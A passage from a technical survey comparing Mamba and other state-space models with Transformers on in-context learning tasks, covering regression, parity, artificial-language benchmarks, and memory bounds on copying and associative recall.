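This is one gradient step from zero on a squared error that weights example i by ω_i. The trained matrix P, called a preconditioner, rescales the step by different amounts in different directions to suit the usual distribution of inputs.

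Equal weights were optimal for the earlier regression prompts, where every example came from the same task. Unequal weights help when some examples come from tasks more closely related to the query's. Suppose a noiseless prompt with d = 20 contains 20 examples from an unrelated regression, followed by 20 from the same regression as the query. On the scale where always answering 0 has a loss of 10, the formulas of Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues give a loss of 7.56 for equal weights and 5.12 for the best weights, which are zero for the first 20 examples.

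As in the Markov chains with a switch symbol, the layer needs a delimiter between the tasks to clear its state, and models trained without one did worse. With decays between 0 and 1, an earlier example can never have more weight than a later one, so when the relevant examples came first, a single decay per token could do no better than equal weights, with a loss of 7.56. Separate decays for different parts of the state remove this restriction, because the layer can store the two tasks in different places.

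### Errors that only later examples reveal

A gate works in these cases because the current token contains a sign of what to do, such as an outlier pattern, a delimiter or the value of the label. A mislabelled example may contain no such sign. Suppose two prompts both begin with pattern A and the label −1. In one, five more examples also give A the label −1. In the other, all five give it +1, which suggests that the first label was a mistake. The first token is the same in both prompts, so its gate has the same value and the layer writes the same thing to its state. Later tokens can reduce the first example's weight only by also decaying everything else that part of the state already held.

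Adding layers solves only part of this problem. The gate in a second layer can depend on a summary of earlier examples, so it can reject a late example that contradicts them, but it can't reject an early example based on later ones. A softmax Transformer keeps an early example's key and value separate from the rest, so a later layer can give that example little weight once the query arrives. An SSM can do the same only if the example remains separable from the others in its state.

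## Mamba and Transformers trained on the same function-learning tasks

Most of the proofs about running sums and gates cover a single layer. In early 2024, soon after Mamba appeared, two groups trained full multilayer models on several families of functions and compared them with Transformers.

In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), Park and colleagues trained four architectures from scratch, separately for each task: a GPT-2-style Transformer, Mamba, S4, and S4-Mamba, which puts S4's non-selective recurrence inside Mamba's block. The models had between about 400,000 and 90 million parameters, and most runs lasted 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each. For each architecture, they plotted the best result at a given amount of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

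By their formulas, a Transformer layer of width D uses 12D² + 2LD multiplications per token on a prompt of L tokens, and the two Mamba blocks that replace it use 12D² + 464D. The two counts are equal at 232 tokens. At width 256, Mamba uses about 9% more multiplications than the Transformer on a prompt of 41 examples, while the Transformer uses 45% more than Mamba on a prompt of 512 examples. On the shorter prompts, models matched for size are therefore nearly matched for compute as well.

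The table lists the tasks and Park and colleagues' verdicts. "Gap" means a model learned the task but did worse than the others. MambaFormer is a hybrid described below.

| Task | Prompt | Transformer | Mamba | MambaFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 41 examples, 20 inputs | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| Sparse linear regression | 101 examples, 3 of 20 weights not zero | Learns | Learns | Learns |
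| Two-layer network | 101 examples, 100 hidden units | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| Decision tree | 101 examples, depth 4 | Learns | Gap | Learns |
| Regression with varying outliers | 101 examples, half of them outliers | Learns | Gap | Learns |
| Regression with one fixed outlier | 512 examples, 90% of them outliers | Gap | Learns | Learns |
| Sparse parity | 140 examples, 2 of 10 bits matter | Fails | Learns | Learns |
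| Network with intermediate values shown | 101 examples, 8 hidden units | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| Vector recall | 32 pairs of vectors | Learns | Fails | Learns |

### Regression and the failure of S4

Grazzi and colleagues compared a 12-layer Transformer with 24-layer Mamba and S4 models, all with about 9.5 million parameters, and trained each three times. They used skewed inputs, which varied far more in some directions than in others, and this training made both Mamba and the Transformer more robust to test inputs with a different distribution. Both closely matched least squares with up to 40 examples, the number used in training. S4 did much worse in every test.

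Memory was plentiful in these experiments. This Mamba model's recurrent state holds 196,608 numbers, about 850 times as many as the 230 in the sufficient statistic for regression. Grazzi and colleagues suspected that S4 failed because its recurrence is not selective.

The S4-Mamba runs point to a different cause. Plain S4 also lagged in the regression experiments of Park and colleagues, but S4-Mamba, which has the same kind of non-selective recurrence, came close to Mamba. Most of the improvement over plain S4 therefore came from the rest of the block, which includes the short convolution and the multiplicative gate. This fits the earlier argument that regression requires products of inputs and labels, which a layer can form outside its recurrence. Selection helped more on two-layer networks and decision trees. Grazzi and colleagues did not test a model with gates but no selection, so their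 experiment could not separate the effects of gating and selection.

*Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) supports the same interpretation with a broader comparison. Lee and colleagues trained thirteen architectures with up to about 500,000 parameters on prompts of up to 31 examples and a query. The table gives the squared error of each architecture's best run on regression with 20 inputs, where always answering 0 gives an error of about 20.

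| Architecture | Decay depends on the input | Error after 31 examples | Error after 1,023 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | No | 5.23 | 90.5 |
| H3 | No | 0.96 | 18.7 |
| RetNet | No | 0.02 | 1.77 |
| Mamba | Yes | 0.03 | 41.3 |
| Transformer (Llama 2 design) | No decay | 0.01 | 20.4 |

RetNet, which multiplies keys by values as H3 does, matches Mamba at 31 examples even though its decay is fixed. S4 still does better than always predicting 0, probably because the nonlinear functions between its layers compute some of the necessary products.

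### Prompts longer than those in training

S4, Mamba and the Transformer all do worse when a prompt contains many more examples than they saw in training, as the last column of the table shows. After 1,023 examples, Mamba has twice the error of always answering 0, even though the extra examples contain no noise and come from the same regression. In Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, all three Mamba runs got much worse beyond 40 examples, while two of the three Transformer runs hardly did. Training on more examples per prompt widened the range in which both models worked.

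Position embeddings account for part of the difference between the Transformers. Grazzi and colleagues removed them because the embeddings hurt performance on longer prompts. Lee and colleagues also found that Transformers without them extrapolated better, though still imperfectly.

Mamba stays accurate beyond its training length on some tasks. When assigning points to Gaussian clusters, it had the highest accuracy of thirteen architectures at 255 examples, eight times the training length. In experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, Mamba and the Transformer both kept improving on two-layer networks and decision trees as prompts grew beyond the 100 examples used in training. Regression may be more fragile because an exact solution depends on sums that keep growing, so later layers receive values outside the range they were trained on.

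### What a layer-by-layer probe can show

Grazzi and colleagues also examined how the prediction develops from layer to layer. A trained model's decoder turns the last layer's output into a number. They applied this decoder to the output of every earlier layer as well, then corrected the result with a scale and a shift. For each layer and each of 128 tasks, they fitted these two values on 10 extra queries and measured the error on 40 others. Two adjustable values are too few to solve the regression, so a low error means that the layer's output already contains a good prediction.

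On skewed and sparse regression, the logarithm of the error fell almost in a straight line from layer to layer in both architectures, so each layer removed a similar fraction of the remaining error. On two-layer networks, the error fell gradually after the first few layers. On decision trees, it stayed high for more than half of the layers, though the early layers may have learned something about the tree in a form that the decoder cannot read.

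An iterative optimiser would produce the straight line, but so could any network that spreads its corrections over many layers, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Grazzi and colleagues compared both models with 24 steps of gradient descent, one for each Mamba layer. Both models outperformed gradient descent and a variant of it that transforms the inputs between steps.

Plain gradient descent was a weak baseline, however. Grazzi and colleagues used the step size that guarantees the fastest convergence in the long run. If the input variances range from 1 to 1/400, this step overshoots in the direction of highest variance, leaving 79% of the squared weight error there after 24 steps. A step half as large would remove almost all of that error in one step. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether Mamba runs a better-tuned gradient method. A stronger test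 would be to alter the estimate in a middle layer and check whether later layers correct it.

The probe is more informative about long prompts. With 160 examples, Mamba's error fell in the middle layers and then rose again towards the output. Its state must therefore have held enough information about the examples for the middle layers to reach a good solution, which the later layers made worse.

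### Trees, outliers and intermediate values

Both groups found that Transformers did better than Mamba on decision trees. A tree of depth 4 tests the signs of up to four inputs and returns the value stored at the leaf it reaches. In Park and colleagues' experiments, Mamba learned the task less well than the Transformer at equal compute. In Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, two of the three Transformer runs clearly beat Mamba but the third did not, so the difference also depends on the training run.

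Mamba and the Transformer each did better on one of the two outlier tasks. When Park and colleagues replaced 90% of the examples with the same pair of vectors, Mamba did better, especially when the test prompts contained no outliers. The Transformer did better when half the examples were outliers drawn from a plane that changed with every prompt. A gate can easily detect the fixed outlier because its input is always a vector of ones. The varying outliers have ordinary-looking inputs, and only their labels, which are vectors instead of single numbers, distinguish them from normal examples. Mamba may therefore have written part of the input to its state before it could identify the example as an outlier.

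In the task with intermediate values, each example shows the values of a two-layer network's hidden units between the input and the label. This breaks one nonlinear problem into simpler ones, because each hidden unit is a linear function of the input with negative values set to zero, and the label is a linear function of the hidden units. Mamba did better than the Transformer when the models were small, but worse when they were larger. Mamba's advantage also shrank as the number of hidden units grew from 4 to 16, which increases the number of weights to estimate.

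Vector recall requires the model to return the vector paired with a given key. Mamba's error stayed above 0.1 in all settings, and Park and colleagues attribute this to the size of its state. But 32 pairs of 20-dimensional vectors contain 1,280 numbers, and the recurrent state of the smaller of their two Mamba models holds 16,384. A more likely obstacle is that Mamba's write vectors have only 16 entries, so a layer cannot give 32 keys mutually orthogonal write vectors.

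### Sparse parity

The most striking result in favour of Mamba came from sparse parity. Each input consists of ten values, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. The model has to work out from the examples which two. There are 45 possible pairs, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so ten examples are usually enough. The task is difficult because, as with the cubic function earlier, a plain sum of y_i x_i contains no useful signal. A model could instead keep a running sum for each pair, adding the label times the product of the pair's two values. The correct pair's sum grows by 1 with every example, while the others stay closer to zero.

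*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test with 140 examples per prompt. The Transformer scored 53.7%, Hyena (a model built from long convolutions) 52.0%, an LSTM 51.1%, the non-selective SSM DSS 49.7%, and RetNet 48.7%. An ordinary feed-forward network trained on the examples from a single prompt reached 100%.

The Transformer's small lead over chance is not evidence that it used the examples. A model can ignore them, count how many of the 45 pairs would give the query the label 1 and how many would give −1, and answer with the more common label. This strategy is right 55.5% of the time.

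Park and colleagues found that a two-layer Mamba model learned the parity task, while their Transformers failed even with 24 layers, a width of 768 and a million training steps. The researchers suggested that recurrent computation helps with parity, but the LSTM and DSS are also recurrent and both failed, which counts against this explanation. S4-Mamba, which lacks selection, succeeded, so selection is not necessary. The most likely causes are therefore the convolution and the gates.

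Later work showed that the Transformer fails to learn parity only under certain training conditions. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (2024), which shares two authors with the Mamba study, Kim, Kwon and colleagues trained Transformers on several tasks at once. Training on such tasks usually begins with a plateau, a long period in which the loss hardly falls. The table gives the average number of steps before the loss left the plateau.

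| Tasks trained together | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 3 bits | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 | 35,600 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 |

Every row used the same total number of prompts per step. With six tasks, the Transformer therefore left the plateau on two-bit parity after seeing only as many parity prompts as it would see in 383 steps of training on parity alone. The architecture can represent a solution, but training on parity alone does not find it within a million steps.

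Kim and colleagues also found that during the plateau, a model gives the best answer it can without using the examples. Its accuracy on two-bit parity was then about 55%, which matches the value calculated by counting over the 45 possible pairs of bits. Training on a mix of tasks also shortened the plateaus of Mamba and Hyena. Mamba's advantage on parity is therefore that it can learn the task without the help of other tasks, not that it can compute something a Transformer can't.

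The original failure still appears when the training data contain only parity. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Transformers trained on some of the 45 functions and tested on the rest. Accuracy stayed barely above chance however many functions they were trained on. It became nearly perfect when each example also showed the first of the two relevant bits before the label. The added bit makes the task much easier because the model can identify the first bit by comparing it with the input and then look for the second.

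It is still unclear why mixing tasks helps. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduces the shorter plateau for linear, quadratic and LeakyReLU regression, but not for parity, and notes that there is no clear theory of when diversity helps. When Kim and colleagues trained on other tasks alongside RegBench, a benchmark of artificial languages described below, the plateaus on the other tasks got shorter but the one on RegBench did not.

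### A Mamba layer before attention

To build MambaFormer, Park and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of a Transformer with Mamba blocks, so that attention and Mamba alternate, and added another Mamba block at the start. This first block makes positional encoding unnecessary because its recurrence and convolution depend on the order of the tokens. Their second hybrid, Standard Hybrid, alternates the same blocks but begins with attention and keeps the positional encoding.

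Both hybrids learned parity, but Standard Hybrid needed many more training steps. Park and colleagues then put a single Mamba block at the start of an otherwise ordinary Transformer without positional encoding. This model had fewer Mamba blocks than Standard Hybrid but learned parity almost as quickly as Mamba, so the position of the block mattered more than the number of blocks.

A Mamba block placed before the attention layers can combine each label with the input before it, so even the first attention layer can compare whole examples. An ordinary Transformer needs an attention layer to do this pairing. With the later results on mixed training, this suggests that the Mamba block makes a solution easier to find during training. Park and colleagues did not test whether a short convolution alone would have the same effect.

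Adding attention layers largely fixes the recall problem. MambaFormer almost matched the Transformer on vector recall, and replacing just one of the middle two blocks in an eight-block Mamba model with an attention block also greatly reduced the error. On the other tasks, MambaFormer did about as well as the better of Mamba and the Transformer.

### Artificial languages

Function-learning prompts contain marked pairs of inputs and labels, whereas RegBench, introduced in *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tests learning from unlabelled strings. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from a random automaton with up to 12 states. Every state has one to four equally likely exits, and each exit emits a symbol and leads to another state. The test automata do not appear in training. A prediction counts as correct if the automaton allows the symbol the model gives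 the highest probability.

Transformers clearly outperformed the other nine architectures across a range of training-set sizes. Most of the others, including recurrent and convolutional models, did worse than a method that just counts which symbols had followed the last one or two, unless the training set was very large. The Transformers had learned induction heads that match the last two symbols. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes to recover the frequencies of symbols and short sequences from each model's internal values. All architectures encoded the frequencies of single symbols fairly well, but the Transformers encoded those of pairs and triples more accurately.

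Two differences between the tasks may explain why Mamba struggled on RegBench but succeeded on Markov chains, where one layer kept an accurate table of counts. The Markov chains mostly had two symbols, while RegBench draws from 18, which gives 324 possible two-symbol contexts. The Markov experiments also generated new chains throughout training, whereas RegBench has a fixed training set, so a model must generalise from a limited number of automata.

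When Park and colleagues trained the models on RegBench for longer, Mamba's accuracy rose from 69.4% after 15 passes through the data to 87.8% after 120. The Transformer reached 98.9%, MambaFormer 99.8% and Standard Hybrid 99.9%.

The perplexities reported with these near-perfect accuracies cast doubt on them. Even a model that matched the automaton exactly could not predict which exit comes next, so its perplexity would be about 2.2. Mamba's perplexity on held-out data was 3.32, which is plausible, but the Transformer's was 1.10 and that of both hybrids was 1.01. Either these figures measure something other than ordinary perplexity, or information about the next symbol reached the models. The experiments of Akyürek and colleagues are therefore better evidence of a Transformer advantage. MesaNet later matched a Transformer on a benchmark of the same kind, so that advantage is not inevitable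 when the other model has a fixed-size state.

Mamba, the Transformer and their two hybrids showed no clear difference on GINC, a benchmark which generates its text from a mixture of hidden Markov models. With 64 examples, Mamba scored 87.1%, Standard Hybrid 85.0%, the Transformer 84.2% and MambaFormer 79.6%, with 90% confidence intervals of ±3 to ±8 points. A much smaller LSTM scored highest, at 96.4%. The Transformer had a lower perplexity than Mamba, so predicting the text better did not guarantee a higher score.

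### What equal compute and separate training leave open

Even with equal compute, a small gap in either direction could come from the training recipe, which may suit one architecture better than another. Park and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a fixed learning rate in most experiments. When they switched to AdamW and a learning rate that rose and then fell, Mamba and MambaFormer improved more than the Transformer did. Large Mamba models were also prone to exploding gradients.

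The comparison also depends on whether it uses the best run or the average. In Lee and colleagues' regression experiments, Mamba's best run was almost as accurate as the best Transformer, but the Transformer with the Llama 2 design was clearly ahead when they averaged over all runs.

Most of these prompts are also too short to test the fixed-size state much. For a regression prompt of 41 examples, a 12-layer Transformer of width 256 stores about 504,000 numbers in its cache, only 2.6 times as many as the recurrent state of a Mamba model of the same size. The results are therefore limited evidence about prompts with thousands of examples, where the cache would be much larger. They also don't show whether the rankings would hold in models with billions of parameters.

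*Probing In-Context Learning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to Gaussian kernel regression and nonlinear dynamical systems, testing a Transformer, Hyena and Mamba. Architecture strongly affected the results on these tasks as well, and high-dimensional tasks depended on a curriculum, a training schedule that starts with easier versions. These models, too, learned from synthetic data.

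A network trained on a single family of functions can succeed only by using the examples in its prompt, whereas a language model can also rely on what it memorised in training. Lee and colleagues allowed both strategies in an image task, where a model could either memorise each character's label during training or read it from the prompt. They varied the share of training prompts in which the query's class appeared repeatedly, and Mamba consistently learned to use the prompt once that share reached 90%. RetNet, which had matched Mamba on regression, learned to use the prompt in only 2 of 108 runs and otherwise memorised the labels.

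## Copying and associative recall: looking up one past example

A phone book is a list of arbitrary pairs, so if a question may be about any entry, no sufficient statistic is shorter than the phone book. The same is true of the input when a model has to copy a random string or perform associative recall, which means returning the label that followed a given key.

### The counting bound

Suppose a recurrent model with a state of b bits reads n random tokens from a vocabulary of V and then has to repeat them. Its output depends only on its state after the last token, so it can produce at most 2^b different outputs, while there are V^n possible strings. It therefore copies a random string correctly with probability at most 2^b / V^n. To succeed half the time, it needs

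b ≥ n log₂ V − 1

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every model with a fixed-size state, no matter how many parameters it has or how much it computes per token.

Associative recall needs almost as much memory as copying, even though the model only has to return one label. Perfect recall requires a different state for each of the V^n ways to label n fixed keys, so the state must hold at least n log₂ V bits.

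These limits are high for real models. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares several recurrent architectures with 1.3 billion parameters, each with a state of 262,144 numbers per layer. At 16 bits per number, one layer's state has room for about 269,000 labels from a vocabulary of 50,000.

### How a Transformer finds the right entry

A Transformer can do this lookup with an induction head, the same two-layer mechanism it uses on Markov chains. Suppose the prompt is A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, followed by a second C as the query. After the first layer, the position of the 6 also records the C before it. In the second layer, the query vector from the final C matches the key at the 6, the softmax gives that position nearly all the weight, and the layer outputs 6.

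The same mechanism can copy a string by looking up each output token to find the next one. This fails if a token occurs twice with different successors, so the head has to match several tokens. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that matches the last k tokens and can fail only if the string contains the same sequence of k tokens twice. For 300 random letters, the probability of a repeat is below 300²/26^k, which is 20% for k = 4 and 0.8% for k = 5. A Transformer they trained on copying behaved similarly. Repeated sequences of up to four tokens hardly affected its accuracy, but longer ones lowered it.

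### How a recurrent layer stores the pairs

Koren and colleagues found the same pairing of neighbouring tokens in trained Mamba models, which use the state in place of the cache. They recovered the prompt's table of keys and labels by multiplying a trained model's state by the model's input and output matrices.

The pairs share one matrix, so they interfere. Suppose the write vectors have N entries and the label vectors have D entries, all with length 1 and random directions. The dot product of two write vectors is then about 1/√N in size, and that of two label vectors is about 1/√D. When the layer looks up one key, each of the other pairs adds an error of about 1/√(ND) to the score of every token in the vocabulary. With n pairs, these errors partly cancel and come to about √(n/(ND)). The largest error among V tokens is about √(2 ln V) times that. Since the right token scores about 1, it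 should have the highest score as long as n is below roughly ND/(2 ln V).

Koren and colleagues prove that reliable recall requires ND to grow in proportion to n log V, and that this growth is also sufficient. By the rough estimate above, a layer with 262,144 state numbers could recall about 12,000 pairs, less than a twentieth of what its bits allow. Even this capacity depends on the labels being tokens, because errors then matter only if they change which token scores highest. In the vector recall task of Park and colleagues, where Mamba failed, the same kind of interference would add error directly to the answer.

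### Copying in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best recurrent model. In a second experiment, they trained the models on strings of up to 50 tokens until all of them copied perfectly. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on slightly longer strings, while a Transformer whose position encoding suited the lookup stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

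The counting bound can't explain this failure, because a string of 300 random letters contains 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each. It also can't explain the results for the study's pretrained models. Pythia with 410 million parameters looked up phone numbers more accurately than Mamba with 2.8 billion once the phone book had at least 70 entries. Seventy random ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, and Mamba's recurrent state holds 84 million bits. The state-space models must therefore lose entries because of interference, decay or training (a later section covers training).

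### Recall in ordinary text

Recall also matters in ordinary text, such as an article that repeats an unusual surname. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and examined tokens that complete a two-token phrase found earlier in the same text but rare in the training data. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap between attention and models built from gates and convolutions. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters reached a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

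The gap was unexpected because gated convolutions had solved the recall tests in use at the time. Those tests had one query at a fixed position and a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues replaced them with multi-query associative recall. Given A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, for example, the model must output 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3 for the queries A, C, F, E and B. With a vocabulary of 8,192, two-layer attention models of width 64 solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

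Mamba narrowed the gap with Transformers but did not close it. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba with a Transformer and with Based, their own design, which combines linear attention with softmax attention over the last 64 tokens. At about 360 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 4.88 on recalled tokens, Mamba 2.21 and the Transformer 1.87. The table gives results for models with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

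| Measure | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Perplexity, recalled tokens | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Extraction from documents, FDA (%) | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
| Extraction from web pages, SWDE (%) | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 47.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

The three models have similar overall perplexity and similar scores on common-sense questions, but their scores on extracting information from documents differ by up to 60 points. In synthetic tests, larger states almost always improved recall within each architecture. Among the earlier fixed-state designs, Mamba had the best recall for a given amount of memory.

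### Newer layers with equal states

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and models with newer update rules recall more. But in the billion-parameter comparison by von Oswald and colleagues, even the best recurrent layer scored ten points below the Transformer on recall. Comparisons of whole architectures also don't show which component causes the difference. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, therefore changed one component at a time in small one-layer models, each with a state of 1,024 numbers. The table gives recall accuracy with 32 pairs and 26 possible labels.

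| Layer | Without short convolution (%) | With short convolution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 15.1 | 59.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8 | 98.3 |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3 | 99.2 |
| RWKV-7 with decay only | 39.0 | 95.8 |

The last row shows RWKV-7 without the term that erases old content under a key, much as the delta rule does. That term adds 26 points without the convolution but only 3 with it. The convolution helps every layer more than this term does, although it adds nothing to the recurrent state. It puts a key and its label in the same write, as in the Markov chain experiments.

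Part of the difference comes from the learning rate. At a higher rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without the convolution, and both versions of RWKV-7 exceeded 99% with it. Mamba-2 without the convolution never exceeded 17.2%. Boesch and Wee used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which trains less well than the official one, so their results may understate what the architecture can do. In wider models with larger states, every layer solved the task, so these differences appear only when memory is limited.

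### Why thinking longer does not help

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, can't restore information a model's state has lost. If a model's memory grows more slowly than the prompt length n, it fails at associative recall on long enough prompts, whatever chain of thought it uses.

The proof splits the computation between two people. The first runs the model on the prompt and sends only the final state to the second, who knows the query and continues the run. The second can generate any number of intermediate steps, but each depends only on the state and the query. If the answers were always right, the second person could recover the whole prompt by trying every query on the same state, so the state must contain about n bits.

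The same limit applies to some tasks that don't look like recall, such as deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no cycles. For example, a graph can represent a string of bits with one node for each bit. Every node whose bit is 0 is connected to one hub, and every node whose bit is 1 is connected to another. An edge is then added between the nodes for two neighbouring bits. If the bits differ, the edge joins the two groups into a tree, and if they are equal, it closes a cycle. When the model reads that edge last, it must have remembered the bits to answer correctly for every possible pair.

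Wen and colleagues also trained Mamba and Transformer models on this task. Neither model solved it without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. Both models became almost perfectly accurate when they had a search function that could retrieve parts of the prompt. Wen and colleagues prove that a recurrent model with a chain of thought can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if it can also search with regular expressions (patterns that match text). Adding a single Transformer layer at the end of the network has the same effect, which is one argument for hybrid models.

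### The impossibility triangle

Zhou presents the limit as a conflict between three properties. A model reads T tokens one at a time and answers each query from its final state alone. In the table, d is the model's width, and p and q are polynomials that don't depend on T.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Each state update takes at most p(d) operations |
| Compactness | The state never exceeds q(d) bits |
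| Strong recall | For some fixed γ > 0 and ε < 1 − 1/V, the model recalls γT pairs with accuracy at least 1 − ε, for all sufficiently large T |

The theorem states that no model has all three. It assumes that the state depends only on past tokens and that a small change in the state can't grow by more than a fixed factor in one step. It also limits the number of pairs an efficient and compact model can recall:

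n ≤ q(d) / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

Fano's inequality gives the denominator, which is a lower bound on the bits the state must contain about a label to return it with accuracy 1 − ε. The labels are independent, so the bits needed for each one add up. This extends the counting bound to models that sometimes answer wrongly.

However, the proof never uses efficiency. Compactness rules out strong recall no matter how much the model computes per token, so the conflict is only between compactness and recall. Zhou's example of a compact model with strong recall breaks his own rule that answers come from the final state, because it rereads the prompt from storage that he doesn't count as part of the state. The formula also gives no limit when (1 − ε) log₂ V is 1 or less, as for 32 labels and an accuracy of 20%. The standard form of Fano's inequality gives a limit for any accuracy above guessing.

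Zhou's experiments don't come close to testing the limit. For small two-layer models with 65,536 bits of state and 32 labels, the formula gives a limit of 18,724 pairs at 90% accuracy. In prompts of 32 tokens, gated linear attention recalled nine pairs, linear attention three and Mamba one. Since all three had the same number of bits, the differences come from the layers and their training. Mamba's result is also hard to reconcile with Boesch and Wee's 59% on 32 pairs for a Mamba-2 model with half as many numbers in its state.

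### Changing when the model sees the question

The bound no longer applies if the question comes first, because the model can then ignore every pair that doesn't match. Jelassi and colleagues tested both orders on strings of up to 30 tokens and then on longer ones. Beyond the training length, Mamba did poorly with the key at the end, but with the key at the start its accuracy stayed perfect and it outperformed two of the Transformers. However, the model must read the prompt again to answer a later question about another entry.

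When the user can't choose the order, repeating the prompt has a similar effect. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) gave 16 recurrent language models the document and question twice, so that the question came before the second copy of the document. Accuracy on six tasks rose by 11.0 points on average. But memory limits may not explain all of the gain, because Transformers improved too. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, repetition raised Mamba's accuracy from 34.7% to 46.5% and the Transformer's from 47.8% to 57.8%. The gap between them shrank only from 13.1 to 11.3 points.

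Their theory also puts a limit on how much repetition can help. It relates recall to finding the common elements of two lists, the stored keys and the queries. A model that reads the two lists once has to remember the first while it reads the second. If it reads both p times, it still needs at least on the order of min(n, m)/p bits for n keys and m queries. This bound is negligible for a single query, but when the model has to answer queries about all n keys, a second reading at most halves it.

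A larger state raises the limit but does not remove it. In the same experiments, Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters scored 45.8% on document extraction without repetition, and Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion scored 66.8%. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Mamba-2 has a much larger state, though it also differs in other ways.

External tools remove the limit by keeping the prompt outside the state. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) distinguishes models that can issue one command before answering from models that can alternate between commands and output as often as they need. One search is enough to find a phone number, but copying a long random text takes many, because the model would have to hold the whole text in its fixed-size state if a single search returned all of it.

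| Change | Effect on the memory limit |
|---|---|
| Larger state | Raises it |
| Better update rule, short convolution or training | Leaves it in place, but the model gets closer to it |
| Chain of thought | Leaves it in place |
| Question before the examples | Removes it for that question only |
| Prompt read p times | Lowers the memory needed to about min(n, m)/p bits for m questions |
| Search in the stored prompt, or full attention | Removes it, because memory outside the state grows with the prompt |

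### One example or what the examples share

Many prompts fall between looking up a number in a phone book and fitting a regression. A language model can use the regularities in ordinary text to store it in fewer bits. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of natural passages, copying became harder for Transformers and much harder for Mamba. The largest Mamba model copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly. Regression can also involve recall if a label comes well after its input and the model has to match the two.

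A task can also need a large memory even when its answer combines many examples. Wen and colleagues prove that a model with too small a memory can't determine whether a queried token occurred more than a given number of times. Their vocabulary grows with the prompt, so the model needs more counters as the prompt gets longer. A small table of counts was enough in the Markov chain results because a chain over two symbols always needs four counters. The required state size therefore depends on how many independent facts could be queried later, and each new entry in a phone book adds one.

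## Regression with separated inputs and labels: three demands compared

When a regression label arrives several steps after its input, a model has to look up a past item and fit a rule in the same prompt. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares attention and SSMs on a family of such problems. Its theorems cover simplified layers. The attention layers are linear or softmax, without feed-forward blocks. The SSM layers keep the convolution and the multiplicative writes and reads but drop most of Mamba's other nonlinear functions. The theorems describe the best that any weights could achieve, whether or not training would find those weights. For each problem, Arda and colleagues also trained complete Mamba-2 models and LLaMA-type Transformers, which have softmax attention, rotary position encoding and feed-forward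 blocks.

### Regret and the three demands

At each step s the model receives an input x_s, a vector of p numbers, and a label y_s. The label may belong to an earlier input, the one from step ρ(s):

y_s = x_ρ(s)·θ + noise

The hidden weights θ stay the same throughout the prompt. After step t, the model has to predict the next label, y_(t+1). It has already received the input for that label, because each token also includes the next input.

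The Bayes prediction, which has the lowest expected squared error, is x_ρ(t+1)·θ̂_t, where θ̂_t is the best estimate of the weights θ. This estimate has the same form as in ordinary regression once each label is paired with its own input. To compute the prediction, a model must pair each label with the input that produced it, keep an estimate of θ by weighting and adding the products of these pairs, and find the input x_ρ(t+1) to apply the estimate to.

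Arda and colleagues measure performance by cumulative Bayes regret. If g_t is the model's prediction after step t, the regret over T steps is

Reg_T = Σ_t E[(g_t − Bayes prediction)²]

If regret grows in proportion to T, the average excess error per step does not shrink toward zero. If regret grows like √T, that average shrinks like 1/√T. Most of the earlier regression theorems cover only the error of the prediction after the last example, whereas regret also counts errors in the early predictions, when the model has seen few examples.

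### Why forgetting helps when nothing changes

In the simplest case each label belongs to the input beside it, so the model only has to keep the estimate. One layer of linear attention, or one SSM layer with a fixed decay, can then do no better than

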